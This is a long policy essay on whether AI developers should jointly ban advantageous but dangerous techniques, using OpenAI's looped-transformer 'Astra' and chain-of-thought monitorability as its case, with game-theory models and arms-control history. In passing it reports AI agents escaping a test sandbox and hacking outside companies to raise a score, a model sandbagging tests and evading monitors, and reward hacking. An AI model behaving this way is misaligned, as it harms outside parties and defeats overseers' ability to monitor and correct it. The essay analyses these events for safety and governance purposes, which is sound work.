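# Whether AI developers should jointly ban techniques that benefit only those who use them

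## When a technique becomes a candidate for a joint ban

In early September 2026, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* set off a dispute about how OpenAI had built its new AI model, GPT-6 Astra. According to the article, a technique that improved the model's performance also made it reveal less of its reasoning in readable text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied that the company had limited its use of the technique to keep the reasoning legible. Several safety researchers, some of them at OpenAI, wanted the leading developers to agree on how far any of them may take the technique.

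The dispute raises the general question of when all the developers of a technology should give up a method that would help whichever of them used it. A unilaterally advantageous technique is a method that puts a developer ahead of rivals who do not use it, whatever its effect on everyone together. Most such techniques are ordinary engineering, like a faster way of loading data onto chips, which nobody would propose banning. A joint ban is a prohibition that binds all the main developers by agreement, law or treaty. A technique becomes a candidate for one only if it also creates a danger that falls largely on other people and is big enough that everyone would be better off if no one used the technique.

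Part of a technique's advantage disappears when competitors adopt it too. A company that halves its costs can undercut its competitors, but it loses that lead once they halve theirs. The danger remains, and may grow with each new user. The only benefit left is what customers and the public gain, such as lower prices, and that varies a great deal from case to case.

### Methods, capabilities and products

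A dangerous capability is something a finished model can do. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) rates Astra "Critical" in cybersecurity, which means that with the right tools it can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems, and develop ways to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. Many training methods could lead to that ability, so a rule against it would have to rely on testing the model and could apply regardless of how the model was trained. But a technique may be dangerous even if it adds no new capability, because it makes an existing one harder to oversee.

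Rules on dangerous products cover what a company sells but not what happens before a sale. For example, in July 2026 OpenAI revealed that its AI agents (models that act through computer tools) had escaped a locked testing environment and hacked into at least two outside companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs. The agents were trying to raise their score on a security test, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

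A cap on computing power limits how much hardware a developer may devote to a model, but not which methods it may use. Compliance with a cap is easier to check than compliance with a ban on a method, because inspectors can count chips and meter electricity, whereas a method may be only a few lines of code. But a cap can make a risky method more attractive if the method saves computing power that the developer is not allowed to buy. Astra's design, the looped transformer, may offer such a saving. Studies cited in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model could make future …* (Kahn, 2026) found that it can match a standard design with 50 to 90 per cent less computing power.

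A ban on a use applies to what people do with a finished system. For example, a law might forbid the police to run facial recognition on a political march but leave the software legal. Such a law comes too late if the problem starts in training or in a company's own tests. A ban on a method applies to the developer before there is a system to use. It is less restrictive than a general pause in AI development because developers can still improve their models by any other method, but that also makes it easier to evade.

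### Why developers read what a model writes

Understanding the worry about Astra requires some idea of how a language model works. The model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and converts them into lists of numbers. A stack of layers then processes these numbers. Each layer applies mathematical operations and passes the result to the next, and the last layer produces a prediction of the next token. The model adds that token to the text and repeats the process. Nearly all leading models use a design of this kind called the transformer, whose layers also let the model use earlier tokens when processing each one.

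A transformer with 100 layers can carry out at most 100 layers' worth of steps, each depending on the last, before it produces a token. To go further, it has to write something down and read it back. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) explains that in a standard transformer, written tokens are the only way for information to get from later layers back to earlier ones. With 1,000 tokens of notes, the same model can carry out up to 100,000 layers' worth of dependent steps, but the work has to pass through text after every 100 layers.

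Those notes are the chain of thought, the text a model writes while working towards an answer. Hashim (2026), in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, compares them to the working a person writes down when solving a hard maths problem. A looped transformer passes its internal state through the same layers several times before producing the next piece of text, so it does more computation between one note and the next. Reasoning that stays in the model's internal numbers is hidden reasoning, which researchers also call latent reasoning or "neuralese".

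The way models are trained gives us reason to expect the notes to be honest. In the first stage, pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token across a huge amount of text, and it picks up the habit of writing more or less as people do. In reinforcement learning, which comes later, the model attempts a task many times, a grader (often another program) scores the attempts, and the training process adjusts the model's numbers to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. For models that reason at length, the grader typically scores the result and ignores the notes. Training may therefore teach a model to keep signs of bad intent out of its answers, but it puts no direct pressure on notes that aren't graded. Pachocki (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, gives this as the reason OpenAI made reading the chain of thought its "primary bet" for checking whether its safety training works in situations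 it didn't cover.

Developers have caught a lot of misbehaviour this way. Korbak and colleagues mention models that wrote "Let's hack" or "Let's sabotage" while exploiting flaws in their scoring or manipulating data. *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes a statement by Ryan Greenblatt, who helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in, that the investigators had relied heavily on the agents' chains of thought.

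Monitorability is how well a reader of a model's chain of thought, usually another AI system, can detect what the model is doing or intends to do. A model has to write down its reasoning to solve a long enough problem, but on a shorter one it may only tend to. Korbak and colleagues put much more trust in the chain of thought when the model has to write it, because a future model could learn to override a tendency. They also concede that nobody has established whether the worst harms require long reasoning. If a model can do something destructive in a few steps, an innocent-looking chain of thought is weak evidence that it won't.

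### A private gain and a shared danger

Businesses in 2026 were complaining about the price of the most advanced models, so a design that does the same work with less computing power wins customers for the company that adopts it. The loss of readable reasoning can hurt people who have no dealings with that company, such as the owners of a system that one of its agents breaks into. Economists call such harm a negative externality. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) illustrates it with a recall of more than 8,000 Volkswagens over a possible brake fault, which put pedestrians and other drivers at risk as well as the cars' buyers. Companies tend to spend too little on preventing such harm because they do not pay for all of it.

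The developer that adopts the technique is also harmed, because it becomes less able to monitor its own model. *Astra is hard to monitor* describes a readable chain of thought as both a private and a public good, and quotes Micah Carroll of OpenAI, who expects monitoring to become a major bottleneck for responsible developers quite soon. A company that needs its models to be reliable will therefore keep some readable reasoning even without a ban. The case for a ban is that the company will keep too little, because it weighs its gain against only its own share of the loss.

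Rivalry then discourages restraint. Askell and colleagues treat responsible development as a collective action problem, in which companies may all prefer a world where everyone takes care, yet each has reason to take less care than the others. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement, "Pacing the Frontier", describing "intense competitive pressure" on every company and country (reprinted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*). Appeals to conscience have not overcome that pressure. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a think tank, asked all developers to halt their largest training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed its open letter, but no developer stopped. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, says this was because none of them could be confident the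 others would follow.

A six-month halt is a much larger sacrifice than giving up one design choice, so the failure of 2023 does not show that a narrower request would fail. But a ban on a method is in one way harder to trust than a full halt, because outsiders might notice idle data centres, while two training runs that use different designs can look much the same from outside the building. Rivals cannot inspect each other's runs. According to Hashim, the public learned about Astra's design because an anonymous source talked to a reporter. People with almost no facts then argued about it on social media, which the policy writer Dean W. Ball compared to arguing over the finances of public companies without audited accounts.

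This reasoning assumes that being first is an advantage, but Askell and colleagues note that it may not be. Latecomers can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes. If a technique gives only a small or brief lead, developers lose little by not using it, and they may hold back without a ban.

### Four questions for any technique

Whether a technique fits this pattern depends on who gains, who bears the harm, how well people understand that harm, and whether rivals can see the technique being used. The same questions apply to missiles, microbes and neural networks.

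If a technique gives a developer only a lead over its competitors, society loses very little from a joint ban, because the lead would have vanished as soon as the others copied the technique. If customers, patients or soldiers also benefit, a ban deprives them of those benefits. In both cases, whatever a developer would gain from using the technique is also an incentive to break the ban.

When a technique endangers the developer's own customers, lost sales, lawsuits and product regulation already provide some remedy. Askell and colleagues argue that these remedies are weak in AI, partly because buyers can hardly judge how safe a complex model is. They are weaker still when the victims are not customers, and Felstead says most of the risk from the most advanced systems falls on such people.

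Knowledge of the harm can come from counted casualties, experiments, or an argument about what might happen. What is known about Astra falls somewhere in the middle. OpenAI found that the model could deliberately underperform in tests without detection, and that it sometimes evaded the company's internal monitors on sabotage tasks. But these results came largely from tests in which testers told the model to evade monitoring, and in OpenAI's other tests Astra broke security and safety restrictions less often than its predecessor. The results are good evidence that the model can hide things, but much weaker evidence that it would. Developers also differ in the chance of serious harm they will accept for a given gain, so two of them can agree on every test result and still disagree about a ban.

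A promise to give up a technique is worth something only if others can see whether it is kept. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, said in June 2026 that it would expect to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same; Felstead quotes the condition. Verification here means how parties to a ban check that the others keep it. In the game-theory paper *Racing to Ruin*, a slowdown among rivals depends on transparency and trust, according to the newsletter Import AI (2026). Unfortunately, developers have the most reason to keep secret the techniques that benefit their users most, whether or not there is a ban.

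### What would count against a ban

A technique may be dangerous and still do more good than harm. Cheaper models benefit everyone who uses them. Pachocki thinks the strongest argument for training much smarter models quickly is that people will need them to defend against other AI. A ban that slowed careful developers would also slow those defences. Bans can also hinder safety research. Korbak and colleagues want developers to protect monitorability, but they warn against protecting it unconditionally, because grading a model's reasoning directly may teach it to conceal things but might also make it reason more safely.

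Sometimes a technique is less dangerous than it first appeared, or the safeguard it threatens is worth less. *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes Joshua Achiam of OpenAI, who makes the second argument about the chain of thought. Achiam calls it too fragile to serve as a long-term backstop and objects to coordinating everyone around it. Yo Shavit of the OpenAI Foundation replied that a safeguard's eventual failure is no reason to break it while it is still useful and has no replacement. Shavit's argument seems stronger, but Achiam's point limits what a ban could achieve. If readable reasoning will fade within a few years anyway, a rule that preserves it is justified only if developers use the time to build something better.

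A rule can also target the wrong cause. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that better pretraining and some changes of architecture improved models' ability to reason without writing anything, and that reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data could increase their control over what they write. Both abilities are indirect measures of monitorability. If the findings are right, a ban on looped transformers alone would not stop the chain of thought from becoming less informative for other reasons. OpenAI had just adopted that design, so it has an obvious interest in blaming other causes too. But its results still include architecture among the causes, so they are a stronger argument against relying on such a ban alone than against having one.

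Finally, a ban may bind only the developers who were already careful. Anthropic has warned, in a passage Felstead quotes, that a slowdown that lets the least cautious catch up "could leave everyone less safe". If outsiders cannot see whether a developer is using a banned technique, those who keep the agreement would fall behind, and those who break it would have the least readable models. That could be worse than no ban, since without one the careful developers might stay ahead. Axios reports that American companies and officials have a similar fear about China, where developers are closing the gap with models that anyone can download. An agreement among American companies would not bind those developers.

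## What models of rivalry say about when a ban pays

Whether developers need a joint ban depends partly on how dangerous the technique is. If the danger is very small, they are better off using it. If the danger is very large, each developer has enough reason to avoid the technique whatever its rivals do. In between, every developer will use it even though they would all prefer that nobody did.

### Two companies and one technique

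Suppose that two AI companies can each adopt a new training technique. A company that uses it alone gains an amount g by winning customers, and its rival loses l. If both use it, neither has a lead, and each gains only c, perhaps because training now costs less. Each user also adds a probability p of a disaster that would cost each company D, whichever of them caused it. The expected loss to each company is therefore pD if one of them uses the technique and 2pD if both do. A company can expect these results:

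| | Rival holds back | Rival uses the technique |
|---|---|---|
| **Company holds back** | 0 | −l − pD |
| **Company uses the technique** | g − pD | c − 2pD |

If the rival holds back, the company does better to use the technique as long as pD is less than g. If the rival uses it, the company gets c − 2pD by using it too and −l − pD by holding back, so it does better to use it as long as pD is less than c + l. When both conditions hold, the company will use the technique whatever it expects of its rival. The rival reasons in the same way, so each ends up with c − 2pD. A ban would give each 0, which is better if pD is more than c/2. So when pD lies between c/2 and the smaller of g and c + l, both companies will use the technique even though both would prefer a ban.

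If g is $10 million, l is $8 million, c is $2 million and D is $1 billion, a ban pays only if pD is between $1 million and $10 million, so p must be between 0.1% and 1%. At 0.5%, a company that uses the technique alone can expect to gain $5 million, but if both use it, each can expect to lose $8 million. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. At 0.05%, each company can expect to gain $1 million when both use the technique, so a ban isn't worth having. At 2%, even a company that uses it alone can expect to lose $10 million, so self-interest is enough to stop both companies from using it.

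The lower limit depends on c, the benefit that remains once everyone has the technique. If a technique only moves customers from one company to another, c is zero, and both companies would gain from a ban however small the danger. The upper limit depends on what a company gains by getting ahead and what it loses by falling behind. If l were $20 million, at a p of 1.5% a company would hold back as long as its rival did, but would use the technique if its rival used it. In this coordination game, also known as a stag hunt, neither company has a reason to change course on its own, whether both hold back or both use the technique.

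Writers on AI disagree about which game describes the race to build more powerful systems. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, model two countries that can each speed up work on AI able to replace human thinking in most tasks. In their model, the race is a prisoner's dilemma when the expected gain from getting ahead exceeds the shared harm from a risky system, and a coordination game when it doesn't. No level of danger guarantees restraint in the model, because if one country speeds up, both suffer the full harm, and the other adds nothing to it by speeding up too. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that the race to superintelligence is a "trust dilemma", in which each side would hold back if it were sure the other would too.

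*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a blog post from August 2026, calculates when the race changes from a prisoner's dilemma to a stag hunt. If a disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, the change comes once the chance of disaster passes 10%. If it is 99 times as bad, the threshold is 1%. The post concludes that in a stag hunt, a treaty would need assurance more than enforcement. The arithmetic is right, but which game real developers are in depends on how they value winning and how likely they think disaster is. In either game, they have to find out what their rivals are doing.

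The middle range doesn't depend on companies calculating perfectly. Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, simulated a population of developers who copy whichever strategy earns the most. Careless developers worked 1.5 times as fast as careful ones but risked losing everything they had earned. When a large prize was close, the group did best with everyone careful if that risk exceeded 33%, but developers became careful on their own only above 78%. Regulation helped between those figures. Below 33%, forcing everyone to be careful made the group worse off. These percentages are much higher than in the two-company example because the loss from a disaster there is a hundred times a sole user's gain. A later review, *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (2022), concludes that penalties applied regardless of circumstances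 reduce unsafe conduct where it does harm, but also suppress useful innovation where it doesn't.

The calculations so far leave out people who don't build AI. Suppose that the disaster would also cost outsiders $8 billion, for a total of $10 billion. If customers gain nothing from the technique, a ban is best for society once p exceeds 0.02%, but the companies won't want one until p reaches 0.1%. Between those values, it would take a law to ban the technique. Suppose instead that customers gain $36 million from cheaper AI when both companies use the technique. Society is then better off without a ban until p reaches 0.2%, but the companies would still agree to one from 0.1%. Between 0.1% and 0.2%, their agreement would benefit them at their customers' expense, as a cartel does, by protecting them from the risk of disaster while denying customers cheaper AI.

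### When the companies disagree about the danger

Neither company knows p, and their estimates may differ widely, just as AI developers' estimates differ about using AI to build its successors. If one company puts p at 0.5% and the other at 0.05%, only the first wants a ban. The second expects to gain $1 million when both use the technique, so by its own estimate it would lose by signing. It might change its mind if it saw convincing evidence that p is higher, or if the first company offered it more than $1 million.

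A very cautious company can weaken its rival's reasons for agreeing to a ban. Suppose that one company puts p at 2% and will hold back whatever its rival does, while the rival puts p at 0.5%. The rival expects to gain nothing if it signs a ban and $5 million if it refuses and uses the technique alone, so it does better to refuse. If the cautious company had been ready to use the technique without a ban, the rival would have expected to lose $8 million by refusing and would have signed. Unconditional restraint still reduces the danger, because one company uses the technique instead of two.

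A company can instead make its restraint conditional on that of its rivals, as Anthropic did in June 2026. For this to work, the rival has to believe that the company would otherwise use the technique. A company that puts p at 2% expects to lose $38 million if both use the technique and $28 million if only its rival does, so its threat to use it too isn't very credible. It would do better to offer the rival computing power, money or a concession on some other technique in return for signing. The company estimates that a ban would save it $28 million, and the rival needs only a little over $5 million to sign, so both could gain from such a deal.

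### Making a ban hold

Signing a ban doesn't remove the temptation to break it. A company that secretly uses the technique while its rival holds back gains g − pD. If inspectors catch it with probability q and the penalty is F, it has no reason to cheat as long as

g − pD ≤ qF.

With p at 0.5%, cheating is worth $5 million. If the penalty is $20 million, inspectors have to catch at least 25% of violations. If the penalty is less than $5 million, even certain detection won't deter cheating. But a company that puts p at 0.05% values cheating at $9.5 million, and with the $20 million penalty it will comply only if detection is at least 47.5% likely. Inspectors therefore have to plan for the least worried signatory. Better inspection raises the chance of detection, and fines or the loss of access to chips could raise the penalty.

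The penalty also has to grow with the prize. In the simulations by Han and colleagues, a careless developer who is caught loses only what it would have earned in that round. When a prize worth thousands of rounds' earnings is close, that loss matters so little that the chance of being caught doesn't appear in their formulas for when developers become careful. The chance of being caught matters much more when the prize is distant and developers depend on what they earn each round.

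Rivals can also punish each other without inspectors or courts. Abraham and colleagues consider a threat to end all restraint permanently if the other side breaks the agreement once. The threat deters violations when restraint benefits both sides reasonably well in the meantime and neither expects the race to end soon. A developer that expects to win the race next year by using the banned technique has little reason to fear retaliation after that. Retaliation also requires someone to notice the violation.

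### When every developer means well

Developers can adopt a dangerous technique even if none of them is selfish. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider a group whose members all want what is best for everyone, but who each judge separately whether to do something that affects them all. Suppose six developers examine a technique that is too dangerous to use, and each independently has a 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe. The chance that at least one of them makes this error and adopts it is 1 − 0.9^6, or about 47%. For N developers who each have a chance r of making the error, it is 1 − (1 − r)^N.

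Bostrom and colleagues call this the unilateralist's curse, after the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the item's value. Similarly, the most optimistic developer decides for everyone, even if the group's average estimate is quite accurate.

The assumption of independent errors matters a lot. Developers who rely on the same tests and read the same papers will often make the same mistakes. If their errors coincided completely, the chance that anyone adopted the technique would fall to 10%, but in that case all six would adopt it.

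Bostrom and colleagues suggest three remedies. Developers can share their data and reasoning before anyone acts, although this may be slow or reveal dangerous information, and they may still disagree afterwards. A developer can also correct its judgement by asking what the technique is probably worth if everyone else who examined it decided against it. In one version of their model, a person deciding alone should act on any estimate above zero, but each of four people should wait for an estimate at least as large as the typical error. Finally, developers can defer to a law, an institution or a vote, even if they privately disagree. If going ahead required votes from at least four of the six developers, the chance of a wrong decision would fall from 47% to about 0.1%.

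The curse also works in reverse when a treaty needs every party's consent, because a single mistaken party can block it. If each of six developers has an independent 10% chance of wrongly rejecting a worthwhile ban, and all six have to agree, the ban fails 47% of the time. A ban that has to bind all the main developers therefore has a better chance if a majority or a legislature can bring it into force.

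Deciding who should vote is harder. Bostrom and colleagues point out that a vote among those able to go ahead leaves out the people the decision affects. It may also leave out everyone who thought the idea dangerous and never developed the ability to carry it out, so the remaining voters lean towards optimism. Both problems are serious for AI techniques, because the harm may fall on people outside the industry and the most cautious researchers may not work at a frontier developer.

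The main objection to such deference is that progress has often come from people who defied the majority. In *The Unilateralist's Curse*, an earlier version of the paper, Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013) admit that their principle seems to imply that Galileo should have obeyed the Church. They reply that people may remember the successes of mavericks better than the failures, and that past societies may have been so deferential that some rash independence did them good. They also concede that easier coordination strengthens groups that are already powerful. A mafia cartel, for example, would do less harm if its bosses found it harder to agree. A ban negotiated among the leading AI companies might likewise strengthen those companies.

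Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the argument but thinks that institutions usually keep the problem under control. A researcher who finds a promising drug molecule with possible side effects should normally pass it on, because later testing is meant to catch such dangers. In his view the curse matters most for rare disasters, poorly regulated fields and new technologies, and he says future AI combines all three. The curse does seem to matter for a training technique whose danger might appear before anyone outside the company has examined it, but it is a weaker reason to ban one that a developer can safely test and then abandon.

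### Why more information can make a race riskier

In the two-company example, each company either uses a technique or doesn't. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models developers who choose how careful to be. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

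Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. If e is 1, a team considers losing to a rival as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team could do better by changing only its own.

For two teams with e at 1 and µ at 2, their formulas give no risk of disaster if neither team knows anyone's capability, including its own. The risk is 33% if each team knows only its own capability and 42% if both capabilities are public. A team that knows it is weak has reason to take chances. When both capabilities are public, a leader that is only slightly ahead has to cut its precautions until its rival has nothing to gain from cutting further. With a lead of 0.2, the leader has a safety level of 0.2 and so an 80% chance of disaster. With a lead of 1 or more,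 it can take full precautions.

Teams in the model learn how close the race is, whereas a ban requires companies to know whether their rivals are complying. The model includes no agreement to monitor, so the result doesn't show that this second kind of knowledge is dangerous. It does suggest that inspectors who check whether a company uses a banned technique should not tell its competitors how good its models are.

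The model also supports a ban more directly. The danger falls as µ rises, because differences in skill then matter more and a team gains less by taking risks. For two teams with maximum enmity and no knowledge of capabilities, raising µ from 1 to 2 cuts the risk from 50% to zero. Armstrong and colleagues suggest steering research towards approaches that offer little reward for risk-taking, and a ban on a risky shortcut would do that.

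Reducing enmity also lowers the risk. Halving it in the two-team example, with µ still at 2, cuts the risk from 33% to 19% when capabilities are private and from 42% to 23% when they are public. More competitors usually raise the risk, which is 60% with five fully hostile teams that know nothing about capabilities. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, find something similar for firms that divide their resources between speed and safety. When more firms share the same total resources, more goes into speed. If the market is large enough, firms race even though each expects reaching the goal to leave it worse off.

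### Two states and a pause on superintelligence

In *Racing to the Precipice*, a disaster is never worse than losing to a bitter enemy. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, drop that limit. They model two states that can either race to superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at almost all economically useful thinking, or pause to make it as safe as possible. There is a 15% chance of a catastrophe that harms both states if a racing state wins, and no chance if a pausing state wins. The 15% figure is based on surveys in which AI researchers estimated the chance of very bad outcomes.

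Winning without a catastrophe is worth 1, and losing without one is worth 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. The loser gets nothing if W is 1 and some of the benefits if W is lower. A catastrophe is worth −C, where C can be much more than 1. The model also includes uncertainty about the technology, σ, which determines how much a state's efforts affect its chance of winning.

With two equally capable states, a W of 1 and a σ of 0.1, a state that races against a pausing rival raises its chance of winning from 50% to 82%. The formulas that Roussel and colleagues give then lead to these outcomes as the cost of catastrophe changes:

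| Winner's advantage (W) | Uncertainty (σ) | Both race if C is below | Both pause if C is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 5.9 |

Between the two values of C, each state will pause if it trusts the other to pause and race otherwise. More uncertainty makes pausing easier because racing against a paused rival now raises the chance of winning only to 68%. A smaller winner's advantage also makes pausing easier because states have less to gain by racing and less to fear from losing. A ban on a technique could therefore be easier to agree on if rivals promised to share some of the benefits of whatever replaced it.

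Unequal states can get stuck in a different way. Suppose one state would win 88% of the time if both raced or both paused. With W at 1 and σ at 0.1, the stronger state will pause once C exceeds about 1.4, whatever its rival does. The weaker state keeps racing until C reaches about 3.6, because racing against a paused leader raises its chance of winning from 12% to 38%. As in the two-company example, one side's restraint gives the other a strong reason to go ahead.

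Roussel and colleagues argue that a pause is becoming more plausible because fear of losing control of AI is growing, and they cite open letters, opinion polls and the creation of government safety institutes. This is the weakest part of the paper, because a poll showing that people are worried doesn't show that a government thinks a catastrophe would be nine times as bad as victory would be good. Two of the seven authors also work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. Their affiliation doesn't affect the mathematics, but the mathematics shows only that a pause can be in a state's interest, not that it is in any real state's interest now.

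In the model, a state that "pauses" can still win, only more slowly and without risk, so the choice is between a careful race and a careless one. The model is therefore a better guide to a ban on one dangerous technique than to a complete halt.

### What people did in a simulated race

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports an experiment on how people behave under competitive pressure, which equations can't show. Participants recruited online played rival technology companies in pairs, and the analysis covered 338 people in 172 pairs. Every round, each player chose Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps and gave a larger immediate payoff. After five rounds, each further round had a 20% chance of ending the race, so it lasted nine rounds on average. The player in front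 at the end won 100 units, and players who tied shared the prize.

A player who had chosen Unsafe and then won or tied risked a setback that would wipe out everything they had earned. The risk grew with the share of rounds in which they had chosen Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. If both players chose Safe throughout nine rounds, each earned 59 units. If both always chose Unsafe, each could expect about 61 units with a maximum risk of 10%, 27 with 60% and 7 with 90%. Yet in all three groups, a player could win the whole prize by choosing Unsafe once against someone who always chose Safe. Players facing the two higher maximum risks would therefore have gained from a rule that made them both choose Safe.

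Participants often chose Unsafe even when the maximum risk was 90%. The data supported neither of the researchers' two preregistered predictions. Participants did not choose Unsafe significantly less often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and their attitudes to risk, measured with a separate choice between gambles, did not significantly predict their unsafe choices.

The rival's last choice mattered more. Among players who were level and had just chosen Safe, a rival's Unsafe choice raised the odds of choosing Unsafe in the next round by more than 80%. The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, being ahead made an Unsafe choice less likely, but the effect was barely significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113). It didn't hold for players who had just chosen Unsafe.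 Fernández Domingos and Han found these patterns only after their original predictions had failed, so another experiment would have to confirm the patterns.

If the effect of a rival's choices is real, a ban could stop one developer's shortcut from prompting another's, as well as remove the temptation to take one. But the experiment didn't offer players a ban, and each player's unsafe choices endangered only that player's own earnings, so it left out the harm to others that is the main reason for banning a technique. The result on risk attitudes also doesn't show that differences between developers are unimportant, because the participants played for small sums and knew the exact odds, whereas AI companies disagree about the odds.

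### What the models leave out

In most of these models, all sides have the same view of the danger. Abraham and colleagues assume both countries have the same information and see the same risks, and Roussel and colleagues assume both states know how bad a catastrophe would be. The two-company example shows how much can change when estimates differ, but even there each company knows what the other believes. Real negotiators have an incentive to play down their fears to get a better deal, or to exaggerate a rival's progress to persuade their own governments to keep racing.

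Companies and states are not single decision-makers either. Roussel and colleagues mention that an American president must consider elections, and that a policy that makes sense for the country over decades may not suit the party in power. Inside a company, safety researchers, product managers and investors may also want different things. The employees who asked for limits on techniques like the one in Astra had no power to bind OpenAI.

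Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, argue that an AI race between states could also start a war, because nobody can count AI capabilities as they count missiles or aircraft. Two governments could each think they were stronger, or one could attack because it feared that the other was about to pull ahead. A rule that slowed the race might therefore reduce the risk of war as well as accidents, but it might make war more likely if one side believed the other was secretly breaking it.

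Most of the models also leave out time. A developer may have to decide many times whether to use a technique, as it learns more about the danger and its rivals catch up. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, adds risks that build up over time and finds that they could create conditions for cooperation. But a delay can let a technique become so common that giving it up is far harder than it would have been at the start.

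Finally, developers can use most techniques to varying degrees. A looped transformer, for example, can repeat its layers twice or fifty times. Roussel and colleagues expect that a state would sometimes do best to continue development with more precautions, but their model doesn't include that option. Developers might agree more easily to limit the number of passes than to ban looping completely. Inspectors would then have to measure how much each developer uses looping, which is harder than finding out whether it uses looping at all.

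## Three earlier decisions: multiple warheads, biological weapons and recombinant DNA

Between 1969 and 1975, Americans decided what to do about three techniques that offered their users an advantage but put many other people in danger. The US government went ahead with missiles that each carried several warheads, and these set off the competition their critics had predicted. It gave up biological weapons, which a treaty then banned, but the Soviet Union secretly broke the treaty. Biologists postponed some experiments with recombinant DNA, a method of joining genes from different organisms, and kept to the pause until they had agreed on safety rules.

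| | Multiple warheads | Biological weapons | Recombinant DNA |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who gained?** | The United States, which alone had them for about four years | Doubtful for a country with nuclear weapons | The first laboratories to use it, then companies and patients |
| **Who bore the harm?** | Both superpowers and anyone a nuclear war would reach | Anyone downwind, including the makers' own citizens | Laboratory workers and possibly the public |
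| **How well did people know the harm?** | Officials predicted it before deployment, then overestimated it | Field trials had shown that the weapons could work | It was a conjecture, which later tests did not bear out |
| **Could rivals see the technique in use?** | They could see flight tests but not deployed warheads | Hardly at all | Mostly, through grants and publications |

### What multiple warheads did for the side that had them

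Early long-range missiles carried one warhead each. In the 1960s, American engineers developed the multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicle, or MIRV, which lets one missile send several warheads to separate targets. The front section of the missile releases the warheads one after another. A simpler design, the MRV, dropped a cluster of warheads together on one target. *Diverting the Arms Race into the Permitted Channels* (Kieninger, 2016), a history based on American records, reports that the United States had stopped adding land-based missiles at 1,054 and that MIRVs allowed it to double or triple the number of warheads at existing sites.

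The Pentagon's public reason for MIRVs was the Soviet missile defence system around Moscow. One nuclear-armed interceptor might destroy a cluster of warheads, but not warheads spread widely through space. John Foster, the Pentagon's head of research, made this case at hearings summarised in the House Committee on Foreign Affairs' *Diplomatic and Strategic Impact of Multiple Warhead Missiles* (1969). He argued that MIRVs made the nuclear balance more stable because they preserved the American ability to retaliate.

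Critics replied that MIRVs would also give an advantage to whichever side fired first. Suppose each side has 1,000 missiles in underground silos, and an attacker needs two warheads to be reasonably sure of destroying one silo. With one warhead per missile, the attacker would use up its entire force to destroy half of the other side's. With ten warheads per missile, it could destroy all 1,000 silos with 200 missiles and keep 800 in reserve. In a crisis, each side would then have a reason to strike before it lost its own missiles. Alexey Arbatov and Vladimir Dvorkin make this argument in a chapter of Krepon, Wheeler and Mason's *The Lure and Pitfalls of MIRVs* (2016), and conclude that fewer warheads per missile make both sides safer.

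American officials also had good reason to think their lead would be temporary. The Soviet Union built much bigger missiles, and *Preferred Limitations in SALT* (Spiers, 1970), a State Department memorandum, put the payload of the largest at seven times that of the American Minuteman. The U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency calculated in 1969 that 400 such missiles could carry 3,200 warheads. Even some supporters of MIRVs told Congress that the Soviet Union would come out ahead once both sides had them. Gerard Smith, the agency's director, raised this at a meeting with President Nixon in June 1969, predicting that in ten years "we will both be worse off" (State Department, *Minutes of a National Security Council Meeting*).

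### Why Washington did not seek a ban

That same month Smith proposed that both countries "stop where we are" by freezing the number of missile launchers and banning MIRVs and missile defences. The United States had flown seven tests of Minuteman missiles with multiple warheads and planned 21 more over the next year. In the House of Representatives, 113 members sponsored resolutions calling on both countries to suspend testing.

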